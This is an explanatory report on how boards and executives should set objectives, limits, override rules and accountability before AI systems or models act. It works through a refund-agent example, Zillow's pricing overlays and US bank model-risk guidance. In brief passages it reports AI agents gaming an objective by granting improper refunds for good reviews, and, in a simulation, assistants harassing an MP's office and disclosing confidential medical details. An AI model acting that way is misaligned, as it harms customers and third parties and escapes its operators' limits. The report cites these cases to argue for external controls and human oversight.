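# What boards and chief executives must specify before an AI system is allowed to act

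## What has to be decided before an AI system may act

Companies and public bodies now use software to make many decisions that employees used to make, such as who gets a loan, what an insurance policy costs or which welfare payments to recover. Programmers wrote the rules for older systems by hand, while newer systems use machine learning to derive them from past data. The most recent development is the *agent*, an AI system that acts through tools or networks, often taking many steps without approval for each one. People in the organisation still have to decide what such a system is for, what limits it has and when a person steps in. They have to decide before it acts, because one software mistake can affect every customer at once.

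A company's board and management share these decisions. The *board* of directors approves strategy and the amount of risk the company may run, and it appoints and monitors the chief executive. *Management*, led by the chief executive, designs and runs the company's systems. Financial regulators have described this division in some detail. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates those regulators, published a code called *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013). Under the code, the board approves the "risk appetite", meaning the total level and types of risk the institution is willing to take on. The chief executive and the heads of risk and finance turn that into limits for each line of business. The head of each line answers for the risk inside it, and an internal auditor or outsider checks whether the arrangement works. The Financial Stability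 Board adds that boards that approve the statement of risk appetite tend to understand it better than boards that only receive or note it.

Guidance on AI is often vaguer about how directors and chief executives divide these decisions. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, puts board members, top executives and department heads into one group of "key decision makers". This group sets goals, permitted uses and escalation procedures, while product teams design, test and monitor. The framework therefore separates leaders from engineers but not directors from the chief executive, a distinction that matters most when the chief executive wants to expand a system that is making money. The banking scheme does distinguish the two roles, though it was designed for financial risk. Directors also have legal duties, which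 the Boeing 737 MAX case illustrates.

### The five decisions

Suppose an online retailer wants an agent to read complaints and pay refunds. The retailer has to decide five things before the agent pays its first refund.

1. The *objective function* is the quantity a system is built or told to maximise or minimise, such as profit per sale or errors avoided. The refund agent could minimise the cost of mistakes, or the time a complaint stays open, or bad reviews, and each choice produces a different agent.
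2. The *domain boundary* is the limit of the tasks, places, people, data and actions for which the organisation has approved the system. For an agent it includes the *authorised scope*, the set of actions, targets and resources the agent has permission to use.
3. A *validity condition* is something that must stay true for people to trust the system's outputs. If the retailer starts selling holidays, an agent trained on returned shoes is out of its depth. Bank supervisors have asked for limits of this kind on models since 2011.
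4. Override rules come next. An *override* is a person's replacement or reversal of the system's output in a particular case, and an *override threshold* is the stated condition at which a person may, or must, do it. An *overlay* is a systematic adjustment to all or many outputs, as when a manager trims every refund by a tenth. An overlay can rewrite the objective without anyone touching the code.
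5. Accountability means naming an *accountable executive*, the senior person who answers for the conditions under which the organisation allowed the system to act.

An objective can look sensible when it is set and still produce bad results. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes an algorithm that helped select patients for a special care programme. Its designers wanted to predict who needed care but had no direct measure, so they used past healthcare costs. Black patients had poorer access to health services, so less had been spent on them than on equally ill white patients, and they missed out on special care more often. Customer ratings would be a similarly unreliable measure of good service. Future Humanism retells, second-hand, an IBM case in which an agent granted improper refunds to win good reviews. Two reasonable objectives can also conflict.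 IMDA gives the example of a support agent that offers refunds to close complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. Someone senior to both teams has to decide which objective takes priority.

An AI system given an objective without limits can pursue it in harmful ways. TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* describes a simulation in which Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, asked six assistants to recover a train fare after the deadline for claims had passed, and told them to try everything possible, whatever it took. Grok 4.7 produced 187 messages in 15 simulated days, 50 of them to a single MP's office. Fable 5.1 took details about the passenger's sick mother from a confidential email and disclosed them to five organisations. Opus 5.5 sent eight messages in twelve weeks. Vals AI ran each model only once, so the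 results are weak evidence of how the models compare, but nothing in the instruction ruled out sending an MP's office 50 messages or disclosing medical details.

Boards and chief executives must decide what an AI system may do even if its error rate is low. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* frames the question as what the organisation has made its chatbot available to "say, receive, promise, and do". The limits must also be enforced outside the agent. IMDA prefers access controls to written instructions. A payment system that rejects any refund above $600 will do so however persuasive the customer is, but an agent with the same limit written in its prompt may be persuaded to exceed it.

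A small-claims ruling has already held a company accountable for what its chatbot said. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a bereaved customer that he could claim a discount after buying his ticket, and the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts that a British Columbia tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars. Small-claims decisions bind only the parties, but a higher court seems unlikely to accept the argument either. Buying the system from a vendor does not remove this responsibility. The *provider* develops a system and puts it on the market, the *deployer* uses it, and customers will hold the deployer responsible. Caetano and colleagues accept that a manager may delegate the building of a system to a vendor, but not accountability for its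 failings.

### How the choices fall to engineers

In an organisation without AI, as Caetano and colleagues describe it, the board sets strategy, management writes rules, and front-line staff apply them, using their judgement where the rules don't cover a case. A clerk can follow an instruction like "be generous with refunds, within reason", but software needs a quantity to optimise and a number at which to stop, so developers have to enter these before the system will run. If no manager has supplied the number, the developer has to pick one, perhaps the value that scored best in testing, and that number becomes company policy when the system goes live.

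Managers may not notice what the instruction leaves out, since, as Caetano and colleagues point out, few are used to stating aims that precisely, and developers often don't know the business well enough to notice either. In *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021) found a similar gap between high-level principles and working practice in American government. Incentives widen the gap, because a middle manager with a profit target has little reason to volunteer a constraint that lowers profit.

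Afterwards it is hard to trace who decided what. IBTimes Australia's *AI Safety for Business*, an opinion piece by a former trial lawyer, observes that firms often never ask who approved a tool or who can switch it off. Walker and Fallon Smith, a company director and the founder of an AI firm, describe large organisations in which the IT department blames the data, the data team disowns the problem and the leadership blames IT. They cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, in which 46% of UK financial firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. This evidence shows that the conditions for engineers to set policy by default are common, though it doesn't measure how often they do so.

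### The refund agent in numbers

All the figures here are illustrative. A wrong refund costs the retailer $400. A human review costs $6 and catches 75% of errors. Let p be the estimated chance that a particular refund is wrong. Sending it to a reviewer saves on average

p × 0.75 × $400 = p × $300

and costs $6, so review pays when p is above 6/300, or 2%. This is the *referral threshold*: the estimated chance of error above which a case goes to a person before anything is done. At p = 5% a review saves $15 for its $6. At 1% it saves $3 and loses money.

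A lower catch rate raises the threshold for review. If reviewers catch only 30% of errors, review saves p × $120 and the threshold rises to 5%, so fewer cases are worth sending to them. IMDA warns that people who approve an agent's actions all day grow tired of alerts and come to trust the machine too much. A catch rate measured at 75% in the first week may therefore fall before the end of the first quarter. IMDA recommends monitoring how often and how fast reviewers override the agent.

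The *stop threshold* is the measured level of error, loss or exposure at which the whole system is halted. Say the agent pays 10,000 refunds a month without review and the retailer will tolerate losing $60,000 a month on them. Then

10,000 × error rate × $400 = $60,000

which gives an error rate of 1.5%, or 150 wrong refunds.

These two thresholds can conflict. If every unreviewed refund has a 1.9% chance of being wrong, no single review is worth its $6, yet the monthly loss is $76,000 and the agent has to stop. Management can then review some refunds even though the reviews cost more than they save, handle fewer refunds, or ask the board for a larger tolerance. Only the last option needs the board, and management might be tempted to skip it.

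The error rate is hard to measure accurately. If auditors miss a quarter of the errors in a sample, as reviewers do, a true rate of 1.5% will show up as about 1.1%, and unless the result is corrected, the agent will keep running past its limit. Small samples also vary by chance. At the same true rate, a sample of 400 refunds should contain six wrong ones but could easily contain three or nine. The total loss depends on volume. At 20,000 refunds a month, a 1.5% error rate costs $120,000.

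The $400 counts money paid in error but not money wrongly refused, so an agent that minimises only wrong payments could score perfectly by refusing everybody. Inside Retail's *Why retailers can’t escape responsibility for AI chatbots* notes that a bot that wrongly tells a shopper no remedy is due can amount to misleading conduct under Australian consumer law.

When nobody can estimate p confidently, a company can sort cases by type. Dayos, a software firm whose own account appears in the IMDA framework, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically check it. Its agent handles about 60% of requests alone, mostly tasks like password resets, with an audit every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

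Halting an AI system is not unusual. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* covers a survey of more than 2,500 industry leaders, of whom 74% said they had shut down or rolled back a customer-service agent over governance failures. Among firms that claimed fully mature safeguards, 81% had done so. Sinch, the communications company that commissioned the survey, reads this as a sign that better monitoring finds more faults. However, Sinch has products to sell, and the answers are self-reported. Even if the true rate is half that reported, a firm would do well to decide what will trigger a shutdown or rollback before problems arise.

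### Who owns each number

The board should set the tolerated loss, because this determines how much harm the company will accept for the benefit. The executive who owns the result should set the objective and the cost of an error, since he or she knows what an angry customer or a regulator's letter costs the company and the engineers do not. Technical staff should produce the error estimate, and someone who neither built the agent nor gains from its expansion should check it. This division applies the banking scheme, so that no one person both sets the limit and estimates whether the system is within it.

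The 2% and the 1.5% are calculated from the other numbers, not chosen, so anyone who wants to change them has to say which input has changed.

The completed specification fits on a page.

| Item | Entry for the refund agent (illustrative) | Who sets or changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective function | Lowest combined cost of wrong payments, wrong refusals and reviews | Accountable executive |
| Domain boundary and authorised scope | Refunds up to $600 on the retailer's own goods; the agent may read orders and pay the original card, nothing else | Accountable executive proposes, chief executive approves |
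| Validity conditions | At most 10,000 unreviewed refunds a month; same products and refund policy; reviewers still catch 75% of errors | Accountable executive; technical staff monitor |
| Cost of a wrong refund | $400 | Accountable executive |
| Tolerated loss | $60,000 a month on unreviewed refunds | Board |
| Error estimate | A probability for each refund; a monthly rate from a sample, corrected for missed errors | Technical staff; internal audit checks |
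| Referral threshold | 2% | Follows from the costs and the catch rate |
| Stop threshold | 1.5% of unreviewed refunds; only the chief executive may restart the agent | Follows from tolerated loss, volume and cost |
| Override threshold | Reviewers may reverse any referred decision and must reverse one that breaches refund policy | Accountable executive |
| Overlays | None without a written reason and an end date | Accountable executive, who reports each one to the chief executive |
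| Accountable executive | Head of customer operations, by name, with power to switch the agent off | Chief executive |
| Provider and deployer | A software vendor; the retailer | Chief executive, by contract |
| Expiry date | Twelve months after approval, or the day a validity condition fails | Chief executive renews; the board re-approves the tolerated loss |

The table includes the power to switch off because Walker and Fallon Smith insist on it, along with stated triggers. They argue that "continuous monitoring" is not oversight unless it specifies when to intervene. The expiry date guards against the business drifting away from the conditions of approval while nobody has a reason to check. Developers may repair faults without asking, but a change to any row goes to the person in the right-hand column. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* recommends senior review in a similar case,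 where an AI tool suggests changes that affect revenue, compliance or customers.

### The objection that no list is complete

The page above may give false comfort, because the most harmful failure could be one that nobody wrote down. The people who recommend such lists largely agree. Caetano and colleagues call a complete set of rules for an AI system "beyond current capability", partly because people don't notice most of the common-sense constraints they follow. IMDA concedes that organisations cannot anticipate every risk in advance and that some will always remain.

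The usual reply is that the list needn't be complete if the system stops or refers the matter to a person whenever something is unlisted. The choice of default does matter. Before 2015, the Australian government already compared tax and welfare records to find possible overpayments, and officials investigated some of the mismatches. That year, as Caetano and colleagues recount, it introduced a system that automatically sent a letter to the person concerned when the records didn't match. If the person didn't answer, the system raised a debt. It assumed that people had earned their income evenly over the year, which was already known to be often wrong. The government later agreed to repay more than 750 million Australian dollars. A missing reply should have sent the file to an official, who under the earlier procedure would have gathered more evidence.

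How well the reply works depends on what is missing from the list. It works well for actions, because software can refuse every tool and payment that nobody has expressly permitted. It works much less well for validity conditions, because neither the agent nor the staff can refer a case they don't recognise as strange. A new kind of fraud that resembles an ordinary return will get an estimate of, say, 0.3% and be paid without referral. The monthly audit may catch it, but only after some weeks and many refunds. Referral also takes staff time, and Walker and Fallon Smith tell boards to ask what happens when the cases exceed the reviewers' capacity. Stopping the system harms the customers who are owed money. Nine documented cases, beginning with Zillow's house-buying business, test both the objection and the reply.

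## Zillow Offers and the overriding of a pricing model

Zillow runs the most visited property website in the United States, and for years it earned most of its money from advertising and referral fees. In April 2018, with that business slowing, it began buying houses itself through a new service, Zillow Offers, which paid owners cash, carried out repairs and put the houses back on the market. By the second quarter of 2021, the service brought in about 60% of the company's revenue. That November, Zillow announced the service's closure, along with write-downs of up to $569 million.

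Much of what the public knows about the pricing comes from a lawsuit by investors. The fullest account is lead plaintiff Jeremy Jaeger's *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), which relies on press reports and five unnamed former employees. No court has decided whether that account is true, so the claims about overlays are still allegations.

### How Zillow priced a house

Zillow usually started from the Zestimate, its algorithm's estimate of a house's current value, which it publishes for more than 100 million American homes. When an owner asked for an offer, pricing staff adjusted the estimate. Other models then forecast how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime, which produced the initial offer. If the owner was interested, Zillow inspected the house, subtracted repair costs and made a final offer. Owners could take up to 90 days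 to complete the sale, and repairs and resale took longer still, so Zillow had to forecast prices well in advance. It eventually concluded that forecasting them six months or more ahead was too hard, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*.

In February 2021, Zillow began using the Zestimate as the initial offer in some markets. In *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (2022), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington noted that this removed the pricing expert from that step. Zillow kept the inspection before the final offer.

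Zillow had some evidence that its offers were accurate. That month its chief analytics officer said that when owners refused an offer and sold elsewhere, the sale price differed from the offer by less than 1%. But this comparison leaves out the houses Zillow bought. If half of the estimates were 5% too high and half were 5% too low, they would be right on average. Zillow would still overpay for the houses it bought, because owners who know their street tend to accept high offers and refuse low ones. In early 2021 house prices were rising fast enough to hide a problem like this, because a house was usually worth more by the time Zillow sold it.

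### A volume target and a profit guardrail

Rich Barton, a co-founder of Zillow, returned as chief executive in February 2019 and announced a target of buying and selling 5,000 homes a month. He expected the cost of handling each house to fall as volume grew. Zillow also set a profit "guardrail" of plus or minus 200 basis points per home, meaning it aimed to make or lose no more than 2% on each. It hoped to make its money from transaction fees and from services such as mortgages, and a large profit on resale would have been a sign that it was offering owners too little.

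At first, higher offers would have served both goals. Profit per home before interest was 668 basis points in the last quarter of 2020 and 549 in the first quarter of 2021, far above the guardrail's upper limit. Zillow bought only 1,856 homes in the first quarter, about 620 a month. Paying more would have lowered profit to within the guardrail and won more houses.

The goals conflict only when offers are so high that buying another house would breach the lower limit. Someone senior then has to decide whether to buy fewer houses or breach the limit. Neither of the district court's two main rulings describes a rule at Zillow for making that decision.

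### What investors allege about Project Ketchup

According to the complaint, managers concluded in early 2021 that the model was underestimating the growth in house prices. Zillow was making too much on each house and losing ground to Opendoor, its largest competitor. They responded with Project Ketchup, whose name was a pun on catching up.

Jaeger alleges that Zillow added overlays to the prices reached by its algorithm and pricing analysts, without changing the algorithm itself. A former data scientist recalled that the first overlay was introduced around the end of May 2021 and raised offers by about 400 basis points on average. He believed the total had reached 700 to 800 basis points by July. The district court summarised the alleged increase as 400 to 800 basis points.

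A former pricing analyst described a related addition, the Offer Calibration System, which appeared in his spreadsheet as a value he could not change. At first it added around $10,000 to about one offer in ten, but by September it affected nine in ten. He once priced a house at $800,000 and saw $75,000 added, or more than 9%. An average of 4% or 8% can therefore include larger overpayments.

Purchases rose to 3,805 homes in the second quarter and 9,680 in the third. The third-quarter pace, about 3,200 a month, was nearly two-thirds of the target that, according to the complaint, Barton wanted to reach by 2024.

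Some employees objected. The analyst was asked to review houses that had not sold after 60 or 90 days, and he always found that they would have sold at his price but not at the higher one. He complained to his manager, who he says never followed up, while the machine-learning team insisted that the system was working properly. The data scientist asked his superior whether the company was worried about overpricing and was told that it had an increased appetite for risk. He thought the project unofficially ended around August, once Zillow knew it would reach the pace needed to meet its annual goal, but he did not think Zillow removed the overlays.

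Zillow disputes that managers overruled the model. Its lawyers argued in 2022 that there was no distinction between adjusting the pricing models and applying these additions. The analyst's account gives that argument some support, since he believed the additions reflected where the machine-learning team expected prices to be in 60 to 90 days. But an analyst looking at the spreadsheet could not tell whether an addition corrected a forecast or was chosen to reach a purchase target. The court did not settle the matter because, on a motion to dismiss, it had to accept the complaint's allegations as true.

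### How large an overlay the guardrail allowed

Jeremy Wacksman, the chief operating officer, told an investment conference that profit per home in the second quarter of 2021 was about 576 basis points. If everything else stays the same, each point added to the offer takes about a point off the profit:

profit after the overlay = 576 − overlay

The result stays between −200 and +200 only if the overlay is between 376 and 776. An overlay of 400 leaves +176, which is inside the guardrail, while an overlay of 800 leaves −224, which is outside it. The data scientist's estimate of 700 to 800 includes values on both sides of the 776 limit, so even on the investors' evidence it is unclear whether the average overlay was too large for that spring's market. Zillow had good reason to raise its offers, and an overlay of zero would have broken its own policy.

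But the 576 was not stable. Wacksman attributed a good part of it to rising house prices. Suppose, for illustration, that slower price growth removes 300 points, so that a house bought without an overlay would earn 276. The largest permissible overlay would then be 476.

| Overlay (basis points) | Profit per home if it starts at 576 | Profit per home if it starts at 276 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +576, above the guardrail | +276, above the guardrail |
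| 400 | +176, inside | −124, inside |
| 700 | −124, inside | −424, below |
| 800 | −224, below | −524, below |

An overlay of 700 points could thus go from acceptable to ruinous without anyone touching it.

Other costs were changing too. Investors allege that Zillow cut the amount of repair work and the rates it paid, and that contractors began to refuse jobs. Houses then waited for repairs. Holding a house cost about $225 a day, according to press reports quoted in the complaint. Zillow later planned to sell about 7,000 houses for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, according to the same district court's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024). On a $400,000 house, 60 extra days would cost $13,500, or nearly 340 basis points. That delay would turn the 176-basis-point gain left by a 400-point overlay into a loss of about 160 basis points.

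### The closure and Zillow's explanations

On 18 October 2021 Zillow said it would sign no new contracts to buy houses that year, and blamed a backlog of renovations. On 2 November it announced that it would wind the business down. It had bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032, as Michigan Public (2021) reported, and it planned to cut a quarter of its more than 6,400 staff. It wrote down $304 million for the third quarter and expected to write down another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth.

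Barton attributed the closure to forecasting in Zillow Group (2021), the company's announcement. He said that the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated" and that further growth would make earnings too volatile. Zillow also said that the error rate it observed in its pricing algorithm had been far more volatile than it expected, a passage that the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court quoted in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2025). Neither Barton nor the company mentioned overlays in these explanations.

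In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asked the Supreme Court to take up the case, Zillow Group says that it put scale ahead of large profits on each home and that, because prices were rising fast, it made adjustments to avoid offering sellers too little. When price growth slowed sharply in the summer of 2021, those adjustments "began to overshoot the mark". This is a party's own account in a legal filing, but it fits the arithmetic above. Zillow also concedes that adjustments made while prices were rising fast stayed in force after growth slowed.

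It is harder to establish how much of the loss came from the overlays. The 2024 ruling cites Jaeger's claim that Zillow disclosed an average overpayment of 5% to 7%, and notes that the overlays were about the same size. This match suggests that the overlays caused the overpayment, but an unexpected slowdown in prices could have produced a similar figure without them. Both probably contributed, since the overlays used up the margin that would have absorbed the slowdown.

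### Jaeger v. Zillow

In August 2021 Zillow told investors that its purchases were rising because of better pricing models and strong demand. In the lawsuit, Jaeger claims that this was misleading because the overlays were the real cause. The defendants are Zillow, Barton, Wacksman and Allen Parker, who was then the chief financial officer.

In December 2022 the district court let nearly all of the case proceed, dismissing only the claims about some forward-looking remarks at the investment conference. The court found it plausible that senior executives knew of the overlays, given the scale of the project and the importance of Zillow Offers to the company. In August 2024 it certified a class, allowing investors who bought Zillow shares between 5 August and 2 November 2021 and lost money as a result to sue as a group. The Ninth Circuit upheld that decision in September 2025. None of these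 rulings decided whether the claims are true.

The appeals court refused a rehearing in January 2026, and Zillow petitioned the Supreme Court in June, according to the Court's docket for *Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger* (2026). The petition concerns the link between the company's statements and its share price, so a ruling would not decide whether the overlays were reasonable. In its August reply, Zillow Group (2026) accused Jaeger of misstating the evidence. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* reported in July that the trial is set for September 2027.

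### What a written override rule would have had to say

A rule for overlays at Zillow would have had to start with the reason for each one. If the model was underestimating price growth, the pricing team could measure the error, set the overlay to match it and remove the overlay after correcting the model. If managers wanted to pay above their best estimate to buy more houses, they were changing the objective, and the person responsible for it would have had to approve the change openly.

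The rule also needed a maximum overlay size that moved with the market. Under the guardrail, the overlay may not exceed the profit per home expected without it, plus 200 basis points. Staff would recalculate this limit every few weeks from current prices, repair costs and selling times. Each overlay would expire after perhaps 30 days, and someone would have to justify renewing it. According to the data scientist, the overlays outlasted the goal they served, and an expiry date would have prevented that.

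Resale profits arrive too late to be the only warning. A house that Zillow bought in June might not sell until autumn, and by then the company had bought thousands more. At $400,000 each, the third quarter's purchases cost about $3.9 billion, so every 1% added to the offers cost about $39 million. The rule therefore needed a cap on how many houses Zillow could buy at raised prices before it had resold a reasonable sample of the first ones. It also needed earlier signals, such as the share of houses unsold after 60 days or the share listed for less than Zillow had paid. According to a report by the investment bank KeyBanc, 66% of the houses were listed below their purchase price by the end of October.

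A threshold for stopping purchases would have had to count houses under contract as well as those already bought. Zillow stopped signing contracts in October but still bought 8,594 homes in the fourth quarter because it had already agreed to buy them. If it had waited until losses on the houses it owned reached its limit, it would have gone well past that limit before purchases ended.

Finally, Zillow needed to record the algorithm's price, the analyst's price and the final offer separately, and compare all three with what the house later sold for. Bank supervisors recommend similar tracking of overrides. The comparison would show whether the overlays were correcting the model or making it worse, and would keep executives from crediting the model with purchases Zillow had won because of the overlays. It would also show whether the analysts' adjustments to individual houses improved on the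 algorithm's prices.

A strict rule might not have saved the business. If prices were as hard to forecast as Barton said, a company that kept to its guardrail might never have bought enough houses to cover its costs. But Zillow would then have owned far fewer houses when it learned that its two goals were incompatible. Staff knew about the overlays and, according to the investors, warned that they were too high, but the warnings did not trigger any limit.

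### What the record shows about the board

Neither the 2022 nor the 2024 ruling describes the board approving the overlays, receiving a report on them or setting a limit on losses from house purchases. The former employees mentioned only executives. One said that management made the shift to more aggressive buying together with "the Zillow executive level". Another remembered a company-wide meeting, attended by Barton, where the higher offers came up.

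This silence is weak evidence about what directors knew, because Jaeger can prove that the company and three executives misled investors without showing what happened in the boardroom. Ownership may also matter. Barton and his co-founder Lloyd Frink, who became executive chairman in 2019, held all of a class of shares carrying ten votes each. They were two of the people best placed to question the growth target, and one of them had announced it.

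The division of duties used by financial regulators suggests which decisions should have gone to Zillow's board. The chief executive could have authorised a 400-point overlay that kept profit inside the guardrail without the board's approval. But the data scientist's superior spoke of an increased appetite for risk, and the Financial Stability Board's code assigns that decision to directors. The board would have had to approve any overlay large enough to take expected profit below −200 basis points, as well as a limit on how many houses Zillow could buy on those terms.

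## Bank guidance on the limits of models, 2011 to 2026

Zillow was not a bank, so no bank supervisor was checking whether it tracked its overlays or knew how far ahead it could trust its forecasts. American banks had received guidance on both subjects in April 2011 from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers usually call this guidance SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third federal bank supervisor, adopted it in 2017 with technical changes, and all three agencies replaced it in April 2026.

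In this guidance, a model is a method that uses statistics, economics, finance or mathematics to turn data into a quantitative estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default. *Model risk* is the potential for harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused models. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, its version of the 2011 text, gives two main causes of this risk, which are errors in the model and the use of a sound model where it doesn't apply. People can misuse a model unintentionally because markets and customers change, as Zillow found with its overlays.

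### From a statement of purpose to rejection

Suppose a bank wants a model to estimate how likely a car loan applicant is to default within two years. Under the 2011 guidance, the developers begin with a clear statement of the model's purpose, such as pricing loans on new cars for salaried borrowers. They document the theory, data and mathematics, and compare their approach with alternatives. If they use a proxy for data they lack, they have to identify and justify it. Under the same guidance, the designers who used past healthcare costs to measure medical need would have had to defend that choice in writing.

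The developers should then test the model to find where it stops working. They feed in extreme values, change several inputs at once and look for estimates that swing wildly. They might find that the car-loan model works only for people earning between $25,000 and $200,000 while unemployment is below 8%. The income range is a domain boundary, and unemployment below 8% is a validity condition.

People who neither built the model nor have a stake in its approval should validate it before the bank uses it. The guidance describes the aim as "effective challenge", which depends on incentives, competence and influence. Validators need explicit authority to take their findings to more senior people, because even a skilled validator does not provide effective challenge if they cannot get anyone to change the model. The model's users are a poor substitute because they are less likely to question a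 result that benefits them, and they may take good profits as proof that the model is sound. Zillow's profits in early 2021 could have reassured its managers in the same way.

Validation can also include thresholds for acceptable error. The guidance gives the example of *value at risk*, an estimate of the loss that a trading portfolio should exceed only rarely. At a daily level of 99%, losses should exceed the estimate on 1% of days, or two or three days in a year of 250 trading days. Ten such days would be very hard to explain as bad luck. Four could easily be chance, but four in one week would suggest that the model reacts too slowly when markets change. Banks should therefore check whether the bad days cluster as well as how many there are.

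Car-loan defaults take longer to appear. For models with long forecasts, the guidance recommends early-warning measures that begin soon after launch. For car loans, one such measure might be the share of borrowers who miss their first payment.

While the model is in use, staff should notice when conditions approach its limits as well as when they exceed them. At 7.5% unemployment, the bank still has time to test the model on data from an earlier recession or tighten its lending. If the bank waits until unemployment reaches 8%, it may already have made thousands of loans based on poor estimates. The guidance also calls for a review of every model at least once a year.

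Under the guidance, a bank should not use a model with significant deficiencies until it has resolved them, except under very tight constraints. If the deficiencies are too severe to fix, the bank should reject the model. If the errors of a model in use fall consistently outside the acceptable range, the bank should redevelop the model, and risk-control staff should have the authority to restrict its use. But the guidance sets no figure for acceptable error, and it does not require banks to set a threshold at which they must stop using a model. A bank could follow the guidance closely and still make bad loans for months while its developers rebuild the model.

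### Duties of the board and senior management in 2011

Under the 2011 guidance, the board is ultimately responsible for model risk, although it generally delegates the work to senior management. Senior managers write the policies, assign competent staff, oversee model development, review validation and audit findings, and make sure problems are fixed. They also report regularly to the board on significant model risk and compliance with policy. Directors should make sure the risk is within their tolerance and order changes if it isn't. The board or its delegates approve the policies and review them every year.

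The reports have to cover models both individually and together. Ten lending models might each look acceptable while all relying on the same forecast of house prices, and the head of a single business line would have little reason to notice the overlap.

Below senior management, each model has an owner in the business who is accountable for its use and performance. The bank also keeps an inventory that records any restrictions on each model's use, who is responsible for developing and validating it, and how long it should remain valid. This last entry resembles the expiry date in the refund agent's specification. The guidance refers to "senior management" as a group and does not require one named executive to answer for model risk across the bank. It also does not require the chief executive to certify the controls, as a rule for stockbrokers did in the Knight Capital case.

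### What overridden loans reveal about a model

According to the 2011 guidance, people will sometimes override almost any model, and an override is a sign that the model has limitations or isn't performing as intended. Banks should document overrides, evaluate the reasons for them and track how the overridden cases turn out. If overrides are frequent or consistently improve the results, that often means the model needs revision.

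Suppose the car-loan model declines anyone with an estimated chance of default above 8%, because the bank loses money on average beyond that point. In one year the model assesses 5,000 applications, and loan officers approve 300 that it declined. Two years later the bank groups those loans by the reason officers recorded for approving them.

| Reason for approving the loan (illustrative) | Loans | Defaults the model predicted | Actual defaults | Actual default rate |
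|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal income that the model treated as unstable | 120 | 12 | 4 | 3.3% |
| Customer well known to the branch | 100 | 10 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Branch behind on its lending target | 80 | 10 | 19 | 23.8% |
| All overrides | 300 | 32 | 34 | 11.3% |

The seasonal workers defaulted far less often than the model predicted. If their true default rate were 10%, four or fewer defaults among 120 loans would occur less than 1% of the time. The bank would miss this error if it checked only the totals, because 34 applicants defaulted overall and the model had predicted 32. The model handles seasonal workers' income incorrectly, and the developers should correct it so that these applicants no longer depend on a sympathetic loan officer.

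When officers approved loans because they knew the customer, the borrowers defaulted about as often as the model predicted, at a rate above the 8% limit. Loans approved to help branches reach their targets did much worse, and the bank should stop officers from approving loans for that reason. Few officers would write that reason down, so an auditor might have to check whether overrides cluster at the end of each quarter.

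The bank cannot so easily test an override when an officer turns down someone the model would have approved, because there is no loan and therefore no default to count. Credit records showing how that person repaid other lenders can supply some of the missing evidence.

The guidance doesn't define a high override rate or set an override threshold. The rate also depends on the denominator. Officers here overrode 6% of all the model's decisions, but if the model had declined 1,500 applicants, they overrode 20% of its refusals. The guidance explains how to study overrides, but banks have to decide for themselves who may override the model and when an officer must.

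The 2011 text also deals with overlays. A bank that adds a safety margin should define and measure it, because a margin that is cautious at first may not stay cautious. When a bank adjusts a model, it should compare both the original and adjusted forecasts with what happened. At Zillow, a routine comparison like this would have put the pricing analyst's findings about unsold houses in a report, so they would not have depended on his manager following up a complaint.

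### What the agencies kept and removed in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies issued a shorter text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. It keeps the basic sequence of purpose, testing, validation and monitoring.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Development begins with a clear statement of purpose | Generally the same |
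| Independence of validators | No part in building or using the model, and no stake in the result | Enough independence to stay objective; rigour matters more than organisational structure |
| Use before validation | Only with documentation, reports to senior management and other controls | An urgent business need may justify it, with suitable controls |
| Serious deficiencies | No use, or very tight constraints, until resolved; reject the model if they are too severe | Corrective action may be warranted; no mention of rejection |
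| Range of inputs | Test extreme values and watch for conditions that approach the limits | Assess limitations regularly; no mention of extreme values |
| Persistent errors | Adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model | The same remedies "may be warranted" |
| Routine review | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model |
| New uses | Verify that any extension is valid | Consider further analysis and review the existing controls |
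| Overrides | Evaluate reasons, track results, revise the model if they are frequent or helpful | No mention |
| Board and senior management | Board sets tolerance; senior management runs the framework and reports to the board | No mention; banks identify the individuals responsible for key activities |

The 2026 guidance entirely omits the two items at the bottom of the table. It never uses the terms "override" or "senior management", and the only board it mentions is the Federal Reserve's.

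The guidance mentions overlays twice. A model that no longer performs as expected may warrant an overlay, an adjustment or redevelopment, depending on the bank's policy, and a bank's analysis of a vendor's model can support an overlay on that model's output. Neither passage calls for an end date or a check on whether the overlay improved the results, so a bank could follow both and still keep an overlay too long, as Zillow did.

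The definition of a model is also narrower and now excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The 2011 text warned that spreadsheets built by users were particularly prone to model risk. A fixed sum added to an offer in a spreadsheet, like the $75,000 in the Zillow complaint, might now fall outside the definition. The Australian welfare system, which applied a simple averaging rule to people's income, probably would too.

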